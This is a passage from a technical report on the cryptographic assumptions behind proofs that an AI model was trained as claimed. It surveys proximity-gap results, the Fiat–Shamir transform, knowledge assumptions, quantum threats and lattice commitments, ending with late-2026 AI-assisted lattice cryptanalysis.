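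*Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) followed in April with a simple counterexample for codes over prime fields whose points form a regular pattern, the kind that practical systems use. For these codes, the gap fails at a distance of about 1/log n below capacity. *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (Kambiré, 2026) gives a detailed proof based on a sketch by Krachun and Kazanin. For a list of four billion values, log n is 32 in base two, so the counterexample affects a strip about three percentage points wide, up to a constant factor that depends on the rate.

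The Ethereum Foundation, which supports a blockchain that uses such proofs, had meanwhile offered a $1 million Proximity Prize for settling the remaining questions. Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi (2026) set out these questions in *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement*, and in July added concrete estimates of attacks. *Reed–Solomon Mutual Correlated Agreement Beyond the Johnson Radius* (Jo, 2026) extended the proven range for some codes.

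Much stronger results arrived in September. In *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed–Solomon Codes up to Capacity*, Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a fast method for finding every codeword near a given list, for distances approaching capacity. The original version worked at low rates, and a revision extended the method to all rates. A day after the original appeared, Jeronimo (2026) posted *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, which builds on the method to prove proximity gaps up to any fixed margin below capacity. Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026) give simpler versions of both proofs in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* and say that AI tools helped solve both problems.

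The September theorems are compatible with the counterexamples. Jeronimo fixes a margin, such as one percentage point, and proves that the gap holds for every sufficiently long list. In the counterexamples, the margin shrinks as the list grows.

However, designers cannot simply go back to testing 64 positions. Jeronimo's theorem limits the bad choices of z to at most about nᶜ of the auditor's q possible choices, where the exponent c depends on the margin. Harsha and colleagues give c only as some function of the margin and the rate. If n were 2³², c were 5 and q were 2¹²⁸, the bound would be 2¹⁶⁰, which is larger than q and so gives no guarantee. Harsha and colleagues' version also requires the prime behind the number system to be larger than k, which excludes the binary number systems that some proofs use.

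Little published evidence shows how the designers of deployed systems have responded. ArkLib's *The Million-Dollar Window* (June 2026) states that current systems run on "conservative provable bounds". If the report is right, their designers have given up the saving in the last row of the table. The report describes a project in which AI agents wrote computer-checked proofs about the problem. The agents found exact thresholds for some small codes but left the question open at practical sizes.

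An auditor who holds an older certificate would need to know which bound its designers used. Disproving the conjecture removes the justification for counting two bits of security per position, although it does not itself produce a forged proof. With 64 positions at a rate of ¼, the Johnson bound supports only about 64 bits of security. Ray and El Jazmi do not say which bound sets the number of positions in their regression proofs.

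Some hash-based training proofs avoid the issue by using other codes. Kaizen's commitment scheme, Orion, uses a Spielman code, which is faster to compute than a Reed–Solomon code. But two of its codewords may differ in as little as 5.5% of their positions, according to a largely AI-compiled table on the website alinush. Even if each tested position caught a cheating developer with probability 5.5%, the auditor would need to test more than 1,500 positions for 128 bits of security. Orion also had a soundness flaw that came from the protocol's design rather than the hash function. Thomas den Hollander and Daniel Slamanig published a repair in 2024.

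### Hash functions designed for proofs

In a hash-based recursive proof, the developer has to prove that the auditor's checks pass, and many of those checks consist of hashing Merkle paths. The proof also has to include hashing when the developer shows that a secret batch belongs to its committed dataset, because the developer cannot reveal the batch. SHA-256 shifts and combines individual bits, which takes many equations to express in arithmetic modulo a prime.

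*Poseidon*, a hash function that Lorenzo Grassi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses only additions and multiplications modulo the prime. Its one non-linear operation raises a number to a small power, such as 5. Computing x⁵ takes three multiplications (for x², x⁴ and x⁵), so a proof system can express it in three short equations.

Ray used Poseidon for this reason in a recursive FRI-based system whose proofs stay the same size however long the computation runs. Ray suggests using the system for a model that keeps learning as new data arrives, since the developer could extend the old proof instead of starting again. However, Ray tested it on a chain of hashes, not a training run. Ray also describes Tip5, another hash function made for recursive proofs, which combines small powers with table lookups.

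Poseidon is a candidate for entry 9 like any other hash function, but years of failed attacks on SHA-256 are not evidence that Poseidon is secure. SHA-256 dates from 2001 and protects much of the internet, so cryptographers have had far longer to study it and more reason to do so. Poseidon also has the kind of simple algebraic structure that Barak says designers of ordinary hash functions try to avoid. The Ethereum Foundation now offers a $1 million Poseidon Prize for work to strengthen the function, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation forms post-quantum security team, adds $1 million research prize*.

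A cautious developer could publish its dataset commitment with SHA-256 and use Poseidon only inside the proof. It would then have to prove that both commitments are to the same data, which means computing SHA-256 inside the proof at least once for every record. Without that step, the proof would have the same gap as Sharma's system.

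## What must be assumed for a short proof that anyone can check

All the proofs of training described so far depend on a hash function or on a group in which some problem seems hard. The first premise of the argument from the catalogue is that every short certificate of training depends on an assumption of this kind. But how much an auditor has to assume depends mainly on whether it can question the developer and whether the developer has data to hide.

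### Proofs that need no assumption

If length does not matter, an auditor can have a sound proof without assuming anything, such as the colouring proof with suitable commitments.

Oded Goldreich and Johan Håstad showed in 1998 why a short version probably does not exist for NP statements in general. If the two parties exchange c bits in total, they can have at most 2ᶜ conversations. A computer could go through them all and work out how well the best prover would do, to decide whether the statement is true. If c grew only as fast as a power of the logarithm of the statement's length, this method would solve 3-SAT far faster than the algorithm OpenAI published in October 2026.

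Some statements without a hidden input have short proofs that need no assumption. In the GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, the verifier works back through a computation layer by layer, using the sum-check protocol at each layer, as zkSecurity's *10 Must-Read Papers That Shaped Modern Zero-Knowledge Proofs* explains. The exchange is short if the computation has few layers. Training has many because each step needs the weights from the step before, so a run of 100,000 steps has at least 100,000 layers.

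A certificate about secret data needs an assumption because it refers to a short commitment, which is binding only as long as nobody can find a second dataset that fits it. This is true of any certificate that begins with such a commitment, even if the rest of the proof assumes nothing.

### A short proof for a live auditor

In a live audit, collision resistance is enough for the rest of the proof too. Kilian's 1992 protocol uses a *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, which is a proof written out so that a false one has errors almost everywhere. The verifier can then judge it by reading a few symbols. The parties exchange four messages:

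1. The auditor picks a hash function at random from a family and sends it.
2. The developer writes out the PCP, hashes it into a Merkle tree and sends the root.
3. The auditor sends a list of random positions.
4. The developer opens those positions.

Suppose the PCP has 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, and reading three of them exposes a false proof half the time. Repeating this check 128 times means reading 384 symbols, each sent with a path of 100 hashes, so the developer's answer is about 1.2 megabytes. But the developer would first have to write out all 2¹⁰⁰ symbols. zkSecurity calls PCPs impractical for this reason, and researchers developed the hash-based systems described earlier as a workable replacement.

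The exchange convinces only the auditor who took part, because a record of it does not show that the auditor chose the positions at random after receiving the root. If the auditor and developer had agreed on the positions in advance, the developer could have made only those positions look right. A developer with twenty regulators and a thousand customers would therefore have to go through the audit with each of them, or ask them to trust an audit done by someone else.

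### Replacing the auditor with a hash function

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir removed the live verifier from a method for proving one's identity, turning it into a signature scheme. Silvio Micali applied the same idea to Kilian's protocol in 1994. The developer hashes the statement together with the root and uses the output as the list of positions to open. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check the opened symbols. If the developer changes anything in the PCP, the root changes, and so do the positions.

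The transform gives a dishonest developer one new advantage, the ability to fail in private. In a live audit, forty questions are enough even if a cheater has a 50% chance of passing each one, because the auditor notices the first wrong answer. Without an auditor, the developer can discard a failed attempt and start again from a slightly different root. After about a trillion attempts, one would probably pass, and a graphics processor can compute a trillion hashes in minutes. Designers therefore aim for a chance of about 2⁻¹²⁸ that any one dishonest attempt passes.

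David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the transform is secure if the hash function is a random oracle (entry 8 of the catalogue). In this idealised model, anyone can ask for the hash function's outputs but can do nothing else with it. Micali's proofs then need no hard problem, only a limit on how many outputs a dishonest developer can ask for.

No real hash function is a random oracle. Writing down a random function with 256-bit inputs and outputs would take 2²⁶⁴ bits, about a quarter of the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. SHA-256 is a public program that fits on a page or two. Anyone can study its internal steps, and a proof in the random oracle model does not cover an attacker who exploits them. The model also fits recursive proofs badly, because the developer has to turn the auditor's hashing into equations and a random oracle has no program to convert.

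Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed in 1998 that some schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Other researchers designed protocols specifically to make the Fiat–Shamir transform fail in the same way. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that a standard proof system in commercial use could be made to accept false statements, whichever hash function replaced the oracle.

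Polyhedra, which offers the system, quickly issued a patch based on a change the three researchers had suggested, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025). In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, Arnon and Yogev (2025) proposed a different repair, in which the developer must solve a slow puzzle before it learns the questions. They proved that this works in an idealised model for protocols with three messages, but left longer protocols for future work and warned that attacks outside their model might still succeed.

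Cryptographers disagree about how much the result matters in practice. Justin Thaler told Quanta Magazine that bugs in software for the transform were the more pressing worry, while Canetti called the result "probably a pretty serious attack". In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier (2025) considered the circumstances "still highly contrived", but concluded that nobody can now give a general proof that the transform is secure. An auditor cannot avoid the problem by insisting on a better hash function, because the result holds for every hash function. Arnon and Yogev say that nearly all systems with short non-interactive proofs assume that security in the random oracle model carries over to a real hash function, so the problem is not confined to one product.

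### Assumptions that a public challenge can test

Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* proposed in 2003 to classify assumptions by how people could discover that they were false. The designer publishes a challenge that somebody could solve if the assumption were false, with a solution that others can check. For example, someone who doubts that factoring is hard can try to factor a published number. There is no similar test for the belief that a hash function is close enough to a random oracle.

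Naor states each assumption in the form "no program that runs for time t solves a random problem of size n with probability above ε." A very small ε makes it hard to design a challenge. Suppose someone can factor one number in a billion. If ε is below one in a billion, the assumption is false, but a single published number would almost certainly stay unfactored. The designer could publish several billion numbers and ask for the factors of any one of them, but the challenge would be very long. Naor found a short way to describe such a collection for factoring, but for some other assumptions nobody knows how to do this.

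Naor's four main examples are all in the catalogue:

| Assumption | Entry | Naor's class | What a challenge would involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | 49 | Efficiently falsifiable | A short description of many numbers, of which the solver factors one |
| RSA (finding roots modulo N) | 55 | Falsifiable | A list of about 1/ε problems, of which the solver solves one |
| Difference RSA | 57 | Somewhat falsifiable | Running the solver's program and supplying the examples it asks for |
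| Knowledge of exponent | 109 | None of these | No known challenge |

Discrete logarithms are also efficiently falsifiable. Anyone who can solve random instances can solve every instance, so one random challenge is a fair test.

### Knowledge assumptions

The small group from the earlier examples shows why entry 109 is different. Let g be 2 and a be 8, so that gᵃ is 3. The numbers 16 and 12 form a valid pair because 16⁸ leaves remainder 12, and their exponent c is 4 because 2⁴ is 16. The assumption promises a companion program, called an *extractor*, which would have to produce the 4 along with the pair.

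To refute the assumption, someone would have to present a program and show that it has no extractor. Running the program shows only that its pairs are valid. Naor attributes this difficulty to the form of the assumption, which is that for every program there is an extractor.

Designers accept such an assumption because they want a proof of knowledge. Cryptographers show that a proof qualifies by describing an extractor that could recover the hidden input, such as the dataset, from any successful prover. In Kilian's protocol, the extractor restarts the prover's program from a saved state and queries new positions until it has the whole record. In the random oracle model, it reads the data from the prover's queries to the oracle.

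Without a live exchange or an oracle, an extractor that treats the prover's program as a black box has only the proof to work from, and a one-megabyte proof cannot contain 810 gigabytes of weights. *Impossibilities in succinct arguments* (Campanelli, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) proves that no such extractor exists for short non-interactive proofs in the standard model, which has no idealised components. The extractor must therefore depend on the code of the prover's program. A knowledge assumption is the claim that a suitable extractor always exists.

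In return, designers get extremely short proofs. In 2013, Rosario Gennaro and colleagues used pairings and a knowledge assumption in one of the first practical systems. Proofs in Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016, are 128 bytes long. Groth proved the system secure in another idealised model, the *generic group model*, in which a cheating prover can combine group elements but cannot exploit how a computer represents them.

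### The theorem of Gentry and Wichs

*Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions* (Gentry and Wichs, 2010) gave a reason designers keep resorting to such assumptions. Its theorem concerns proof systems with a *setup string*, which a trusted party publishes before anyone proves anything. Without a setup string or an oracle, a short proof of some false statement would exist, and a cheating program could have that proof hard-coded.

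The theorem applies to a proof system that meets four conditions:

- The prover sends a single message.
- The proof is much shorter than the statement and the hidden input.
- The system works for every NP statement.
- It is sound even when the cheater chooses the false statement after seeing the setup string.

No black-box reduction can derive the soundness of such a system from a falsifiable assumption, unless the assumption is false. A black-box reduction is an efficient program that would break the assumption using the answers of any successful cheater, but not its code. Gentry and Wichs call an assumption falsifiable if it can be stated as a game in which an efficient referee can tell whether the attacker has won. This definition covers one-way functions, RSA, learning with errors and almost every other common assumption.

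The theorem itself assumes that some one-way functions take at least 2^(nᶜ) time to reverse, for some c above zero. The 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT does not contradict this assumption, because the algorithm's running time grows faster than 2^(nᶜ) for every c below 1.

The argument starts with an imaginary cheater that has unlimited computing power. Because the proofs are short, this cheater can attach proofs to false statements so that no efficient program can tell the results from true statements with honest proofs. An efficient program can produce true statements with honest proofs by choosing the hidden input first. If a reduction could break the assumption with the cheater's help, it could do so equally well with this program's help. The reduction and the program together would then break the assumption efficiently, so the assumption would be false.

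An auditor could therefore believe that every problem in the catalogue is hard and still have no argument of this kind for trusting the certificate. The two entries that help most, the random oracle and knowledge of exponent, are not problems that anyone could publish as a challenge.

The theorem does not make any existing certificate insecure or rule out short non-interactive proofs. It also does not cover reductions that run long enough to determine whether the statement is true. Waters and Wu, in *Adaptively-Sound Succinct Arguments for NP from Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, used such a reduction to build the first system that meets all four conditions and rests on falsifiable assumptions. Their system relies on *obfuscation*, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The catalogue has no entry for obfuscation, although researchers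 have since derived it from falsifiable assumptions.

The proofs of Waters and Wu are short, but the setup string contains a scrambled copy of the program that checks the hidden input. For a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the string would be longer than the record of the run.

The theorem also does not rule out a weaker kind of soundness, in which the cheater must choose its false statement before seeing the setup string. Chen and Jin (2026), in *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS*, found barriers to this weaker kind too when the setup string is much shorter than the hidden input. One concerns proofs that the prover can extend step by step, as in Kaizen. Another rules out reductions that make a fixed number of queries to the cheater, all chosen in advance. Every known reduction from the ordinary, polynomial-time hardness of a standard assumption is of this type.

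Jin, Kalai and colleagues (2024), in *Universal SNARGs for NP from Proofs of Correctness*, try to avoid relying on one particular design. Their candidate uses encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data and a method for proving many statements at once. It has the weaker kind of soundness if both tools are secure and some short proof system of the right size, even one nobody has identified, has a suitable formal proof of correctness.

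### Which assumptions deserve trust

In *Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) wrote that security proofs are "ultimately only as good as the assumptions they are based on". They wanted assumptions to be independent of the schemes that use them, and to concern problems with efficient ways to generate instances and check answers. The discrete logarithm and short integer solution problems meet these criteria, but random oracles and knowledge assumptions do not.

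Independence matters because a designer can otherwise assume something very close to the conclusion. Naor gives the example of a cryptographer who presents a new signature scheme with an assumption made to fit it. A colleague then wonders whether the assumption is any weaker than "this signature scheme is secure". The same question applies to entries 84 and 92 in the catalogue. Vercauteren and colleagues list them as "Assumption 1" and "Assumption 2" of Katz, Sahai and Waters, who introduced them for their own encryption scheme.

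Defenders of idealised models point to experience. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, who proposed the random oracle model as a practical tool in 1993, argued that a proof in the model is much better than no proof, because it excludes every attack that treats the hash function as a black box. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes wrote in 2015 that they saw no evidence that a scheme was weaker in practice because its proof needed a random oracle. They also gave examples of designers who introduced new weaknesses by avoiding random oracles.

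The 2025 result weakens the argument from experience because it concerned a product a company was offering. Defenders can still point out that following Goldwasser and Kalai strictly would mean giving up every practical short certificate that anyone can check. A regulator that agrees with Goldwasser and Kalai can instead take part in the audit itself, or ask for proofs only about computations with no hidden input.

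### Keeping the auditor online

*Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) presents a live audit of a developer's promise of *differential privacy*, which limits how much the finished model can depend on any one person's record. Two parameters, ε and δ, set this limit. In the main experiment, ε was 0.55 and δ was one in 100,000, so replacing one record could change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.73, apart from an allowance of δ.

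The proof covers every training step, including the limit on each record's influence and the added noise, as in VeriDP. The noise must be random and hidden from the auditor, who could otherwise subtract it and learn about the data. The developer therefore commits to a secret random string k, and the auditor replies with a random string r. The seed for the run is k ⊕ r, which has a 1 wherever k and r differ and a 0 elsewhere. Neither party can control the seed, and only the developer knows it.

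The commitments work differently from those in short proofs. For each secret bit x, the developer holds a string M and the auditor holds

K = M ⊕ xΔ,

where Δ is a string that only the auditor knows. Suppose x is 1, M is 0110 and Δ is 1011. K is then 1101. To claim that x is 0, the developer would have to present 1101 in place of M, which it could do only by guessing Δ. With a Δ of 128 bits, a guess succeeds once in 2¹²⁸ attempts, however much computing power the developer has. But the auditor needs a K for every committed bit, so these commitments are not short.

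The experiment used two Amazon cloud machines, one for each party. Shamsabadi and colleagues proved 225 steps of training a logistic regression to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The model reached 91% accuracy after about 100 hours. Stopping after 25 hours gave 88% accuracy and a stronger guarantee, with an ε of 0.28.

The model learned from lists of features that a larger network, trained beforehand on public images, had extracted from the pictures. The proof does not cover that network's training. The value of ε comes from a separate public calculation. The experiment chose its batches by shuffling the data, which, as Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge, does not completely match the calculation's assumptions. They say the protocol could choose batches that match those assumptions with negligible overhead.

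Even this audit relies on the random oracle model, because the step that fixes the seed treats SHA-256 as a random oracle. The audit avoids the Fiat–Shamir transform because the auditor's questions do not come from a hash function, but in exchange the proof convinces only the auditor. If the auditor told the developer Δ, the developer could change any committed bit. Outsiders therefore have to trust that this did not happen, and their only evidence of the result is the auditor's signed statement.

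### Proving a computation with no hidden input

The theorem of Gentry and Wichs does not apply when the auditor knows all the inputs, because the auditor could then settle the question by running the computation. For such statements, cryptographers have built short non-interactive proofs from learning with errors (entry 100). They designed hash functions that provably make the Fiat–Shamir transform safe in particular protocols, without a random oracle. The first results covered computations with a limited number of layers. In 2021, Arka Rai Choudhuri, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin extended them to every computation that takes polynomial time. Arnon and Yogev caution that proofs based on such hash functions are often too inefficient for practical use.

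A developer that publishes its data, code and random seeds could use a proof of this kind. The auditor would still have to read or hash the dataset, but not repeat a run costing $60 million or more. A developer with secret data could show it to one auditor in confidence, but everyone else would again have to trust that auditor.

Researchers have also built proofs from standard assumptions for some computations that do have a hidden input. But these proofs grow with the memory the computation uses, so a certificate of training would be no shorter than the model.

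## Which assumptions quantum attacks would break, and what then happens to a certificate

An auditor may rely on a training certificate for as long as the model stays in use, and a copyright holder may ask about the data years later. By then, someone may have solved the problem whose difficulty the certificate depends on. Cryptographers have long prepared for large quantum computers, which would solve most of the problems in the 2013 catalogue. In late 2026 they also had to deal with discoveries by AI models, some of them still secret.

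### What Shor's algorithm solves

A quantum computer works with *qubits*, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. This brings little advantage for most tasks, but Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms in polynomial time.

Shor's algorithm finds how a function repeats. An example is the function 2ˢ × 13ᵗ in the small group of powers of 2 modulo 23. For s = 4 and t = 1, the product is 208, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 23. The remainder is also 1 for every other pair in which s + 7t is a multiple of 11, and the 7 is the discrete logarithm of 13. In a group with 2²⁵⁶ elements, an ordinary computer would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find such a pair. A quantum computer would need a number of steps that grows only as a small power of the length of the numbers, here 256 bits.

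The reductions given by Vercauteren and colleagues show which entries Shor's algorithm affects, although they list no quantum attacks. Most of entries 14 to 93 reduce to discrete logarithms or factoring. Some, including entries 19, 48 and 70, have no stated reduction, but we can tell from their definitions that the algorithm affects them. Entry 70, for example, is the problem of telling whether a given prime divides φ(m), where m is the product of two secret primes and φ(m) is the product of those primes after subtracting 1 from each. Anyone who can factor m can compute φ(m) and do the division.

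Shor's method solves the problem in entry 46, discrete logarithms in *class groups*, which come from quadratic number systems. The method works in any finite commutative group in which a computer can calculate efficiently, including class groups. The catalogue records only that this problem is at least as hard as factoring, which leaves open whether it is harder.

Entry 53 comes closest to resisting quantum attacks. The problem is to factor an element of a number system that extends the whole numbers with a d-th root of 1. The catalogue records that this is equivalent to factoring whole numbers for d up to 4. It records no result for larger d, where being able to factor whole numbers may not be enough. Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song published a quantum algorithm in 2016 for central problems in such number systems, so a larger d probably offers little protection. The entry also lists no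 use in cryptography.

| Entries | Family | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | Basic primitives | Depends on the construction: tools made from factoring or discrete logarithms fail, while those made from hash functions lose some security |
| 14–48 | Discrete logarithms | Solved |
| 49–77 | Factoring | Solved, with some doubt about the general form of entry 53 |
| 78–93 | Product groups and pairings | Solved |
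| 94–108 | Lattices | No practical attack known |
| 109–128 | Miscellaneous | Mixed: entry 128, a form of discrete logarithm, falls, but nobody knows a fast quantum method for error-correcting codes (111) or quadratic equations (110) |

Under the knowledge of exponent assumption (entry 109), anyone who outputs a valid pair C and Cᵃ could also output the exponent c. Anyone with a large quantum computer could compute c from C alone, so the assumption would become true for every program. The short proofs that use it would still fail, because they also need discrete logarithms to be hard.

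### How large a machine, and how soon

Qubits make errors, so a working machine would use most of its qubits to correct errors in the rest. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take 20 million noisy qubits and eight hours. In May 2025, Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million qubits and less than a week. In March 2026, a Google team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 qubits could break 256-bit elliptic curve cryptography in minutes. The team kept its circuit secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that the circuit was as small as claimed. Other designs from early 2026 assume more efficient error correction and need only tens of thousands of qubits, though they would take longer. No existing machine can carry out any of these calculations.

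Breaking elliptic-curve cryptography takes a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA because elliptic curves use shorter numbers. BLS12-381, the curve used in zkLLMPoT and zkDL, has 381-bit coordinates. Breaking a curve of that size would take about 3,460 error-corrected qubits, compared with 2,330 for a 256-bit curve, according to a formula that Martin Roetteler and colleagues published in 2017. The extra length would therefore not protect training proofs for long.

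In November 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, issued a draft timetable that would deprecate 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. Deprecation means that users could continue only by accepting a known risk. The draft would also disallow 256-bit elliptic curves after 2035, without deprecating them first. CyberScoop gives the same 2030 date for RSA in US federal systems. The European Union's 2025 roadmap asks its members to move high-risk systems by the end of 2030. US systems that hold classified information face a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

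These dates apply to encryption, key exchange and signatures, so a regulator that accepts proofs of training would have to set its own date for refusing proofs that depend on discrete logarithms.

### Hash functions lose some of their margin

Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can search N possibilities in about √N steps. Finding an input for which a function gives a particular 256-bit output would take about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better if it treats the function as a black box.

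Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp devised a quantum algorithm that finds a collision in a 256-bit hash function in about 2⁸⁵ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ on an ordinary computer. But it also needs quantum-accessible memory for about 2⁸⁵ hashes, or some 10²⁷ bytes. Daniel Bernstein argued in 2009 that the same amount of hardware would find a collision sooner if used as ordinary processors. A designer who doesn't want to rely on that argument can use 384-bit outputs, which raise the quantum attack to 2¹²⁸ steps.

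A proof that uses the Fiat–Shamir transform is more exposed, because a dishonest developer can search in private for an attempt that happens to pass. Alessandro Chiesa, Peter Manohar and Nicholas Spooner proved in 2019 that Micali's short proofs, and the more practical systems descended from them, remain sound against a developer who can put questions to the random oracle in quantum form. They bounded the chance of success at roughly

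t² × ε + t³ / 2^λ,

where t is the number of questions, ε is the chance that one dishonest attempt passes, and λ is the length of the hash in bits.

Against an ordinary computer, the main term is t × ε, so an ε of 2⁻¹²⁸ gives 128 bits of security. Against a quantum computer, the term becomes t² × ε, which reaches 1 when t is 2⁶⁴, so the same proof has only about 64 bits. Restoring 128 bits would require an ε of 2⁻²⁵⁶ and 384-bit hashes. In the earlier example of a polynomial with a billion coefficients at a rate of ¼, the Johnson bound required 128 tested positions and about 2 megabytes of paths. With the smaller ε and longer hashes, the proof needs 256 positions and about 6 megabytes of paths.

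Even 64 bits of security would be hard to break, because the steps of Grover's search have to run one after another. At a million hashes per second, 2⁶⁴ steps would take nearly 600,000 years, and a hundred machines would finish only ten times as fast as one.

Live audits raised a different difficulty because the extractor for Kilian's protocol restarts the prover from a saved state. This may be impossible with a quantum prover, since nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and reading one disturbs it. In 2021 Chiesa, Fermi Ma, Spooner and Mark Zhandry proved the protocol secure by finding a way to repair the state after each reading. Their proof requires the hash function to be *collapsing*, a stronger property than collision resistance. Collapsing hash functions exist if learning with errors is hard for quantum computers.

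John Watrous proved in 2006 that the colouring proof reveals nothing to a quantum verifier if the commitments stay hiding. These theorems cover hash functions in general, so they do not rule out an attack on the internal structure of a particular one, such as Poseidon.

### A polynomial commitment made from lattices

Lattice problems offer another way to avoid Shor's algorithm. In the short integer solution problem, or SIS, the solver receives a random table A and must find a list v of small whole numbers, not all zero, such that A × v is 0 modulo q. *Polynomial Commitments from Lattices*, by Cini, Malavolta and colleagues, uses SIS to build a commitment with no setup secret.

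Their starting point is a hash function that multiplies A by the binary digits of its input and keeps the remainder after dividing by q. As a toy example, let A be the single row (3, 5, 9, 4) and let q be 11. The digits 1, 0, 1, 0 give 3 + 9 = 12, which leaves remainder 1. The digits 0, 1, 1, 0 give 5 + 9 = 14, which leaves 3. Adding the two lists position by position gives 1, 1, 2, 0, whose hash is 3 + 5 + 18 = 26, which leaves 4. This equals the sum of the two hashes, a property that SHA-256 lacks.

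Cini and colleagues arrange these hashes in a tree, much like a Merkle tree, and commit to the coefficients of a polynomial at the leaves. Because hashes add up in the same way as their inputs, the developer can merge branches of the tree without losing the link to the original commitment:

1. The developer sends the digits just below the root.
2. The auditor checks that they are small and that they hash to the commitment, then sends a random table of zeros and ones.
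3. Both parties use that table to add branches together, which gives a commitment to a shorter list.
4. They repeat this until the list is short enough for the developer to send openly.

The developer also sends partly evaluated results in each round to show the polynomial's value at a chosen point, and the auditor merges them in the same way.

Adding the branches together makes the numbers grow. In the toy example, one digit has already become a 2. SIS is hard only for small numbers, so q must be large enough that the merged numbers still count as small. Cini and colleagues keep q to roughly the square of the number of coefficients, times a factor that depends on the security level. An earlier lattice scheme needed a much larger q.

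The efficient version uses Module-SIS, with polynomials in the table. Its proofs are shorter than those of the hash-based and earlier lattice schemes that Cini and colleagues compared:

| Number of coefficients | Cini and colleagues | Hash-based (FRI) | Earlier Module-SIS scheme with a trusted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) | 120 kilobytes | 932 kilobytes | Not reported |
| 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 501 kilobytes | 1.4 megabytes | 36.5 megabytes |
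| 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 1.51 megabytes | 2 megabytes | Not reported |
| 2³⁰ (about 1 billion) | 5.17 megabytes | Not reported | 767 megabytes |

The comparison favours FRI, because its figures are for 80 bits of security and the others are for 128. However, the lattice proofs grow faster. They become ten times as long when the number of coefficients rises from a million to a billion, in line with its cube root.

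Cini and colleagues also prove that a developer with a quantum computer cannot cheat in the version with a live auditor if learning with errors is hard. They describe their scheme as the first polynomial commitment with such a proof. The version without a live auditor relies on the Fiat–Shamir transform and a random oracle. Neither version is designed to hide the committed data, so a developer with secret weights would have to add random masks.

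### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, written with unreleased Claude models. One presents a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about *structured* lattices, whose tables follow an algebraic pattern. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. NIST's post-quantum standards ML-KEM (for agreeing on keys) and ML-DSA (for signatures) both use structured lattices.

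Anthropic had shared drafts on 16 November with the US government and independent cryptographers, some of whom belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 specialists. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against the two standards, the algorithm needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. Even for the smallest versions, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits.

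The algorithm gains its advantage only as the *degree* of the structure (the size of each polynomial in the table) grows. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the degree would have to be extremely large, while the standards use 256, 512 or 1,024. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep it at 256 and reach higher security by adding polynomials. Ryan, who works at the security firm Trail of Bits, advised users of the standards to do nothing for now.

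CIRG expects researchers to improve the algorithm in the near future, and says the key question is whether the improvements will make practical systems easier to break. It also mentions separate attacks that run on ordinary computers, which apply OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to structured lattices and take slightly less than exponential time. Although the refutation concerns a logic problem, it has weakened the theoretical case that some lattice problems are hard. The panel does not describe these attacks as a danger to any system in use.

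Anthropic reported that it had found no better quantum attack on *unstructured* lattices, whose tables have no pattern, and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or unstructured. Its other three papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. The panel called this meaningful evidence that unstructured schemes would withstand quantum computers.

According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though it still ranks them among "the strongest public key algorithms available". NIST has chosen HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup encryption standard. On 3 December, NIST (2026) stated that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and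 it urged organisations to adopt them faster, starting with the systems most at risk.

The panel assessed the standards, not commitments for zero-knowledge proofs. It listed versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE among the affected problems and did not mention Module-SIS. Still, the efficient scheme of Cini and colleagues uses structured lattices, so they would need to check its degree and other settings against the new result. Cini and colleagues also describe their method with ordinary SIS, which lacks that structure. Using that version would avoid the problem but lose much of the efficiency.

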